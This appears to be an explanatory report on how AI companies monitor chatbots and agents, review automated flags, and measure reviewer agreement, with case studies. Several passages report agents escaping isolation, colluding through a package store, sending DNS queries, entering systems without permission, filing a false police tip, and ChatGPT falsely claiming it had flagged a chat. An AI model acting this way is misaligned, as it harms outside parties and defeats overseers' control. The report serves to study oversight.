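1. Choose a period of traffic that people have checked, and compute an embedding for each conversation in it.
2. Compute the embedding of each new conversation and find its ten nearest neighbours in the checked period.
3. Average the ten distances to get the anomaly score.
4. Score some normal conversations held back from step 1, and set the threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 of them exceeds it.
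5. Group the flagged conversations by similarity, and have people read a few from each group.

Comparing a conversation with its neighbours is better than comparing it with the average of all traffic. If most conversations are about either cooking or programming, the average falls between the two, where there may be no normal conversations.

The threshold in step 4 flags conversations even when nothing is wrong. At the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, it would flag about 10,000 on such a day, enough work for 139 reviewers, so the grouping in step 5 has to come before reviewers read any of them.

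Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so they can miss a small but serious error. If a chatbot tells a parent to give a child 50 millilitres of a medicine instead of 5, the wrong answer will have almost the same embedding as the right one. The method also treats everything in the checked period as normal. If the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during that period and nobody noticed, later notes of the same kind would get low scores.

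### Grouping conversations and describing the groups

A different approach gives up on scoring single cases and sorts all the traffic into groups that people can browse. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024), works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes short answers to fixed questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
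2. The system computes an embedding of each answer and puts similar ones in the same group.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for it.
4. The system arranges the groups into broader and narrower topics.
5. People look through the topics for anything they didn't expect.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The conversations looked suspicious as a group, but a classifier that reads one conversation at a time would have passed all of them because none broke the rules on its own.

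To protect privacy, Clio also hides groups that contain too few users, so it can reveal a pattern across many accounts but will miss a failure that happens once. It is also limited by the questions in the first step. If they cover only what the user wanted, the groups will show little about what the model did wrong. Anthropic has since let outside partners apply their own research questions to conversation data through a tool called Anthropic Insights. Each partner's setup went through several rounds of revision, including trial runs on a public collection of chats.

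A group's title labels every conversation in the group before a reviewer reads any of them. A reviewer who reads only the title and summary hasn't confirmed much. Reading 20 random conversations from the group is better, because the reviewer would almost certainly notice if a third of the group didn't fit the title. But if 5% of the group were harmful, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 20 would be harmful.

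### Odd sequences of actions

An agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line, can cause trouble through a series of steps that each look routine. To detect this, the operator records every action by type and target, counts how often each type follows another in runs that people have checked, and scores new actions by how surprising they are:

surprise = −log₂ P(action | previous action)

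Suppose a coding agent, after running a program's tests, edits a file 60% of the time and contacts an outside server once in 1,000 times. The edit scores 0.7 and the contact about 10. The operator flags a run if the total score over any short stretch of steps is high. An average over the whole run would work badly, because a few strange steps among 5,000 ordinary ones would hardly change it.

The same idea applies to accounts. In distillation, somebody copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Each question may be ordinary, so the sign of distillation is that linked accounts ask tens of thousands of them.

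Watching each agent separately can also miss what a group of them does. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another wrote files to an internal service for storing software packages and used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, adds that the service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and that OpenAI began handling the matter as a security incident the next day. Coding agents normally write files to package stores, so only a monitor that compares agents could detect the unusual pattern of many agents writing to the same place and reading one another's files.

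### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

OpenAI has tried using people's reactions as a clue, instead of looking for what is unusual. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assessed whether something ChatGPT did might explain the change. They quoted evidence for each problem, then grouped the problems into themes.

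Some of these failures would have been hard to detect from the output alone. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT's code deleted whole rows without asking or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. The code did what it was written to do, so the mistake became clear only from the complaint. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same kind of follow-up offer, which would have been fine in any single reply.

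Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. But most violations may still be elsewhere. Suppose the mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The 5,000 then contain 100 violations, and the other 95,000 contain 950. Reviewers who read only the 5,000 would find about twice as many violations per hour but miss 90% of the total. The factor of two may also be somewhat inflated, because AI judges probably decided what counted as a violation, and they could have been more likely to label a conversation as one when the user was upset.

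The clue is weakest when a harmful answer pleases the user. Many users of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, would have left their conversations in a better mood. The clue is also weak for fraud, because the victim is someone other than the user. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges did find one probable scam, in which a user wanted help rewriting a plea for a gift card, but only because they mistook the distress in the plea for the user's own.

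As a check, the judges compared three models and reproduced differences that users and OpenAI had already noticed, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial and making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that the judges detect real differences, but weaker evidence that they can find problems nobody knows about. Showing that would require a failure that people confirmed only after the judges had reported it.

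OpenAI also tested the judges against labels from human experts, using a mix of real traffic and red-team conversations. GPT-5 did better than the older model o3, which did better than o1, both at detecting problems and at rating their severity from 0 to 7. Most of the improvement in detection came from higher recall. Letting a judge reason for longer also improved its severity ratings, but less than using a more capable model did.

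The test set deliberately contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, so its scores don't show the precision an operator would see in use. The ranking of the judges is more useful than their scores, and it implies that a newer model may find failures in old conversations that an earlier judge missed.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and claimed it might have information about a case. It was running an automated test at Anthropic, in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic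 had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. Software had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small partly because the spam label, which no person had confirmed, happened to be right. If the software had put the same label on a genuine tip, it would have kept that tip from detectives without their knowing.

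The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

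None of the methods above would have been sure to find the tip. Every page in that test was random, so every run was far from every other, and filling in forms was a normal part of the task. Clio is designed to hide rare cases. A judge that checked the whole transcript for anything that might mislead a person would have had the best chance, but only if somebody had run it on that test. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. If a failure appears in one transcript and the company reviews a random tenth of them, it has a 90% chance of missing that failure even with a perfect judge.

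Transcripts need to be read more than once, because people learn later what they should have been looking for. In July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August, when it discovered more transcripts of runs with internet access while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR.

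Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is reassuring about break-ins, but a search for break-ins would probably not flag a completed web form. Anthropic found the false tip 19 days after publishing those results.

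Operators can re-read logs later only if they keep them, which conflicts with deleting users' conversations quickly to protect their privacy. Re-reading can also be expensive. In the Hugging Face break-in, which METR investigated, the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, and that the investigators were still unsure whether the AI's account was accurate.

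### How OpenAI monitors its agents

Because of these incidents, some previously unforeseen failures are now known. By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI set out its own approach on November 18, 2026, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now monitors its most advanced models in almost all internal and external uses, including every internal use with tools, as 日本時事新聞 reports. What it looks for depends on where the model is:

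- During research, models work in environments cut off from the internet. If a monitor detects that one has reached it, the system calls the security team and stops the work automatically.
- When staff use a new model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The monitors then concentrate on attempts to take data out or send confidential material to the wrong place.
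- After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages of the internal system in order: activation probes, a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. This is a longer version of the cascades used for chat, and a person becomes involved only after the automated stages. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the monitoring's computing overhead at 20% during development.

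Much of this work depends on reading models' written reasoning. OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor, and a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning. Records of actions and network traffic don't depend on that reasoning, because an agent that contacts an outside server leaves a trace even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

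On September 20, an agent working on a search task during training found a gap in its isolation and used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

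OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In the September case, a faster switch would have made little difference unless somebody had also given the order sooner. The automatic stop removes the wait for an order by acting on the monitor's label before a person judges it. This is sensible for a training run, because a false alarm wastes some computing time but staff can restart the work.

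## How human reviewers check automated flags

Companies usually have someone read a flagged conversation before reporting it to the police, because a wrong report is much harder to undo than a training run that a monitor stopped by mistake, which staff can restart. How much this review helps depends on what the reviewer sees, the order in which they see it, and whether anyone else looks at the case.

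### Review procedures and their costs

The hypothetical service from the discussion of thresholds sends reviewers about 1,855 flags a day, of which 855 are true violations. The table compares five procedures for reviewing these flags. It assumes, as before, that each reading takes five minutes and that a reviewer reads for six hours a day. It also assumes that comparing a verdict with the software's label takes an extra minute, that two reviewers disagree on 10% of cases, and that a specialist needs an hour per case.

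| Procedure | Reading time per day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or reject the label on screen | 155 hours | 26 |
| Judge first, then see the label | 186 hours | 31 |
| Two independent reviewers, with a third for disputes | 325 hours | 55 |
| Audit of a random 5% | 8 hours | 2 |
| One reviewer, who escalates 2% to specialists | 192 hours | 33 |

Confirming or rejecting a label is the least demanding way to have a person read every case. It also gives the weakest evidence that the label is right, because a confirmation can come from careful reading or a quick click, and experiments have found that a suggested answer can sway people's judgement. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires choosing a new category and writing a reason, a tired reviewer will be even more tempted to agree.

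An operator can test whether a reviewer accepts wrong labels by slipping in deliberately mislabeled cases. At two such cases a day, a reviewer would see 40 in a month of 20 working days. If the reviewer confirmed 12 of them, their true rate of accepting wrong labels would probably be between 18% and 45%. This estimate is rough, but good enough to distinguish a careful reader from someone who confirms nearly everything.

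When reviewers judge first, they read the conversation and record a verdict before seeing the software's label. They can then change their verdict, but the system keeps both versions, so the operator can count how often the label changed a decision. If reviewers switched 40 verdicts to match the label, and colleagues who read those cases without the label agreed with the original verdict in 30, the label would be making the reviews worse.

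Reviewers who can't see the label still know that software picked out the cases in their queue. Mixing in some unflagged conversations makes a case's presence in the queue a less reliable sign that it was flagged. Adding one unflagged conversation for every ten flags would take about three more reviewers.

A second independent reviewer is most useful when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of true violations. One reviewer would miss about 86 of the 855. With a second reviewer, and a third person to settle disputes, the service misses a violation only if two of the three dismiss it. If their errors are independent, that happens 2.8% of the time, or in 24 cases. But if half of each reviewer's mistakes come from cases that everybody misreads, the service misses about 49. Doubling the staff would then catch 37 more violations a day, rather than 62 more.

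In an audit, the software's labels take effect without individual confirmation, and people check a random sample afterwards. Over 30 days, a 5% audit would cover about 2,800 cases and measure precision to within two percentage points. It would not help users who were wrongly flagged in the other 95% of cases. At this service, it would soon show that over half the flags are false, which is a good reason not to ban anyone based on the software's label alone.

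Escalation reserves the longest reading for the most serious cases. When a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates it more deeply and rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. In the table, the 2% of cases that go to specialists take about a fifth of all reading time. As in a cascade of monitors, the weakness is that specialists never see cases the first reviewer wrongly dismissed. Sending them a few dismissed cases each week would show how often that happens.

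Some cases reach reviewers through user reports instead of automated flags. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that people can report a chat shared with them, and that automated systems and a trained team review these reports. But the chatbot may mislead users about how to reach a person. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the chats of a man who spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had told the man it had marked his conversation for human review, though it had no means of doing so.

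### What the reviewer should see

A message such as "I'll be waiting by her car at six" could come from a stalker or a thriller writer. To tell which, the reviewer needs the surrounding conversation, including the model's replies, and sometimes earlier conversations too. Reading more context exposes more of someone's private life, so the operator has to decide how far back a reviewer may look. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and has them work within secure systems.

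The reviewer also needs the policy clause that the flagged output may violate, in the version that applied at the time. Reviewers can answer a specific question such as "Does this threaten a specific person?" more consistently than "Is this violent?" Recording the clause also shows when reviewers chose the same label for different reasons. Two reviewers might both confirm a "violence" label, one because of a threat and the other because the model explained how to make a weapon.

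A classifier's score gives the reviewer no reason to agree or disagree with a flag. An AI judge can give evidence, as OpenAI's judges do with quotations, and the reviewer can check whether a quoted passage means the same thing in context. But a quotation chosen to support a flag also draws attention away from anything that counts against the flag. Showing the quotation after the reviewer's first reading reduces that risk.

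Reviewers need an "unsure" option, or doubtful cases will end up as confirmations or dismissals. Someone then has to decide what happens to the unsure cases. If reviewers confirm 60 of 100 flags, reject 25 and are unsure about 15, precision could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. Leaving out the unsure cases would give 71%, which looks more exact than it is. A sudden rise in unsure verdicts may be an early sign that people are using the system in ways the policy doesn't cover.

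### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers can agree on most cases because most cases are harmless. If each reads the same 1,000 conversations and marks 100 as violations, they will agree on at least 800, even if they mark none of the same conversations.

| | Reviewer B: violation | Reviewer B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: violation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reviewer A: harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
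| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 cases, or 92%. If each had marked 10% at random, they would still have agreed on 82%, because both would have chosen "violation" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

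κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) here, or about 0.56. In the table, 140 conversations have a violation label from at least one reviewer, but only 60 of those have one from both.

Real labels can look much like this. Mishra and colleagues' two human labellers had a kappa of 0.66. Their results imply that they agreed on about 92% of exchanges, but that both labelled as harmful only about 92 of the roughly 172 exchanges that at least one of them did.

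Kappa also depends on how common violations are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of violations and wrongly mark 5% of harmless cases, with independent errors. If half the cases are violations, their kappa is 0.72. If 2% are, it is 0.23, although their error rates haven't changed. So a lower kappa on a random sample of traffic than on a queue of flags doesn't show that reviewers have got worse. Publishing the full table along with the kappa helps.

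Kappa is also meaningful only if the reviewers worked without seeing the software's labels or each other's verdicts, because two reviewers who both copied the labels would have a perfect kappa of 1.

### Why a verdict is not ground truth

Even when two independent reviewers agree, they can both be wrong. They may misread slang in the same way, or the record may lack a message that would have changed both their minds. Where the policy is vague, there may be no correct label.

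A verdict also applies to only one question. A reviewer can usually tell from the text whether a user broke the rule on violence, but whether that user will attack someone is a prediction. The reviewer may be right about the first and wrong about the second for the same conversation, so a database with a single "confirmed" field will mix the two up.

Later events give limited evidence of whether a reviewer's decision was correct. If a company reports a user and no attack follows, the police may have prevented one, or the user may never have intended one. If the company dismisses a case, it will usually hear nothing more about the user unless something terrible happens. A company that trains its next monitor on reviewers' decisions should therefore record who made each decision, what they saw and which criteria they applied, so that others can revisit it.

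### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at the town's secondary school, five of them children. She then apparently killed herself (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). She had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025.

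O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the policies and banned the account that month. It didn't contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

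After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The plaintiffs give a different account of the June 2025 decision. Family members and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed more on September 2. The September complaints allege that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended referring it to the police, and that company leaders vetoed the referral. They also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and that the company put its reputation ahead of safety.

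Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the company's investigators report to him. He also rejected the claim that the people who make these decisions don't prioritise safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town for OpenAI's failure to report the account. British Columbia has also sued the company for not notifying the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

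Some press reporting supports part of the plaintiffs' account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes about a dozen employees discussing whether to alert the police before management decided against it. The reporting doesn't establish whether the safety team formally recommended alerting the police and was overruled.

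Neither side disputes that the software flagged the right account or that a person confirmed the violation. They disagree about the human decision that followed. A more accurate classifier would not have changed that decision. If the plaintiffs are right, a more careful first reviewer would not have changed it either, because the failure was a manager's decision to override the reviewers' advice. This is a strong reason to record each person's recommendation separately from the final outcome.

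Hindsight makes the flag look more informative than it was. Many people who write about gun violence never attack anyone, and a reviewer cannot tell which of them will from a category such as "attack planning" alone. OpenAI may have applied its criteria at the time reasonably when it concluded that it saw no imminent plan. Those criteria may have been too strict, and the company has since changed them.

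O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, which don't require a stated target, means and timing, the company would report the account it had banned in June 2025. The same facts had led to no referral under the earlier criteria, so an operator can't treat the first verdict as ground truth.

O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had worked with experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would have been before the shooting. If so, rereading recent bans under the new criteria might have led the company to report the account in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any rereading. It would not have to take much staff time. If a company had 500 recent bans for violence and spent an hour on each, one specialist could finish in about 83 working days, and could start with the cases closest to the old threshold.

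OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. Only the police contacts concern what happens after a reviewer decides to refer someone. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day. The company says they are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that it supports this with links to only two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases can't show how often the referrals were justified.

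A higher number next quarter would also be hard to interpret. Looser criteria would raise it even if users were no more dangerous, and more users or a lower threshold in the monitor could too.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans. The most useful addition would be the number of cases at each stage (flags, reviews, escalations and referrals), along with what the police found. Even then, the figures would leave out the people reviewers wrongly decided not to report, unless independent reviewers reread a sample of the unreported cases.

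Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police, who arrested her. OpenAI follows the same order of steps, but a single case is little evidence of how often Anthropic refers people or how high it sets its threshold.

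The woman faces a charge of making a written threat, which is a felony in Florida. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary", and she apparently didn't know that employees could read it. Her arrest doesn't show whether she would have attacked anyone, since the messages are the alleged offence. If a company counted such arrests as confirmed flags, the measured precision of its monitoring would partly depend on how broadly local law defines a threat.

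### The reviewers' workload

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" of people who cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages they have to handle. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also describes the people who review threats to others as a "small team". That team could ban accounts and refer threats to the police, but under the policy at the time OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm.

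Companies limit what they send to human reviewers because there are so many cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or at least 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal intent in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. If a reviewer handled 72 cases a day, five days a week, reading one conversation from each of those people would take about 3,300 reviewers and leave them no time for other cases, such as threats or fraud.

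The obvious way to cope is to read faster, and an older case gives an idea of the pace. In late 2021, OpenAI signed contracts with the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled violent and sexual text to help build a filter for OpenAI's models. Perrigo (2023) made this public in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. According to PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*, the workers had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which left them about two to three and a half minutes per passage if they took no breaks.

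Those workers labelled training examples instead of live flags, so a hurried mistake could have trained the filter incorrectly but would not have led directly to a ban. The work also harmed some of them, who said the material had left them mentally scarred. Sama said they could see therapists individually or in groups, but the workers who spoke to the press said only group sessions were available. Rotating reviewers away from the worst material and keeping shifts short would require more staff than the figures given above.

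Agents produce even more records to review. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, says OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for signs that its agents did things they shouldn't have. In June 2026, agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public data on bushfires without permission. OpenAI discovered this on September 29 and told the state government after a 48-hour review. Because the discovery took about three months or more, a faster review would have made almost no difference to when the government heard.

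### Labels in incident databases

Incident databases have a similar labelling problem but far fewer cases. They collect reports of harm involving AI so that researchers and governments can see which kinds are common. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the public AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity of harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI incidents, group those about the same event and assign categories such as type of harm.

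Both systems build on some earlier human work. Editors at the AI Incident Database review submissions before accepting them, and journalists wrote the articles that the OECD's software collects. But an editor who accepts a report confirms only that it belongs in the database, not that its category is right, because the Tracker's model assigns the category afterwards.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, severity is easy to label because nobody disputes that people died, but the cause is harder. Under MIT's scheme, reviewers record whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether it was intentional. A reviewer who had read only OpenAI's letter would probably choose an intentional human act, while the plaintiffs' lawyer says that the chatbot was "helping plan murders". A label based on the first news reports might also need to change as the courts establish more facts, so the database should store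 each label's date and sources. Calculating kappa separately for each field would keep high agreement on severity from hiding low agreement on cause.

Speed matters less here than in a chatbot's review queue, because nobody loses an account or is jailed while a record awaits review. The workload is also manageable. If a database held 2,000 incidents and each took ten minutes to check, one person could confirm every label in about 56 working days. Two people working independently could each label every record in the same time, and a third would need to review only the records they disagreed on.

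## What experiments show about people confirming automated labels

Human review makes automated labels more reliable only if the reviewer rejects the wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a reviewer confirms a "threat" label on a thriller writer's draft. An omission error is missing something because the software didn't flag it, as when a reviewer checks a conversation flagged for spam and overlooks a threat further down.

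### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the founding experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

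Aviation Today (2000) reported that students using an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

Skitka and colleagues concluded that people did better without the aid, which is true of the events where the aid failed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, also gives the overall scores. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 out of 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. The aid was right on 88 of the events, so students who had both the aid and perfect instruments scored less than one event higher, on average, than if they had always followed the aid.

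The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. A reviewer who claims not to trust the software may therefore still follow it. Professional pilots behaved similarly in a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that such a message alone wasn't enough reason to do so.

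### Confirming a category

Reviewers of AI outputs usually confirm a category, which is closer to what radiologists do when they rate a mammogram. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a category supposedly from an AI. The first ten categories were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

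| Radiologists | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong labels reduced accuracy less among more experienced radiologists, but even the very experienced group misread over half of the wrongly labelled scans. The radiologists also changed about a fifth of the correct labels to incorrect ones. In the main set, 70% of the labels were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored 70%. The table implies overall scores of about 62%, 64% and 71% for the three groups, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as they would have by accepting every label.

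The published summary does not include scores for radiologists who read the same scans without labels. Some of the 12 scans may have been harder, which would exaggerate the effect. A real screening system would also make far fewer mistakes than three in ten.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared labeling with and without suggestions from GPT-4. They hired 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions, many of them about health and vaccines, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's proposed labels met that threshold 40% of the time when workers had not seen them, and between 81% and 87% of the time when workers saw them first.

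The researchers then scored GPT-4's answers against both sets of human labels. The same answers had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against those from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. This supports the concern that confirmations can raise a monitor's measured precision when the monitor hasn't improved.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. In the unaided labels, four quotations mentioned basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 in the assisted labels. Workers with suggestions felt more confident but took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation instead of 54, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Highlighting GPT-4's choices in advance raised the share of its labels chosen by all five workers from 8% to 38%, so high agreement between reviewers who saw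 the same label is poor evidence that the label is right.

The study shows that suggestions move human labels towards the model's. It can't show how often this made the labels worse, because these themes are subjective and some suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to look through a simulated social media feed and report illegal posts under the correct legal category, so their answers could be marked right or wrong. One group saw a single AI-suggested category with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several categories. The researchers made the AI's advice wrong for one of the two illegal posts each person saw.

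| Advice | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggested category with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several categories | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Near misses, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a case of hate speech, did more harm than irrelevant suggestions. This is worrying because a decent classifier's mistakes are likely to be near misses.

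Participants took about half a minute longer per post with the balanced arguments and may have been slightly less accurate when the AI was right, although that difference could be chance. If both differences are real, the single suggestion gives better results overall only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The participants were ordinary users with a few minutes' practice, and professional moderators might be better at resisting wrong suggestions.

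### When automated sorting helped

The Swedish MASAI trial found that software can sort cases and improve the results of human reading. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

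*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists did 44% less reading, with no significant increase in false positives.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings after a normal result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.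 The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the interval cancers as a fall of 12%, from 93 cases to 82. That fall could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. This range was still enough to meet the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for fewer interval cancers.

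MASAI measured the average effect of an AI that was usually right, while Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at what happened when the labels were wrong, so their results don't contradict each other. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, when the AI missed the cancer, radiologists spent less time looking at it and their sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

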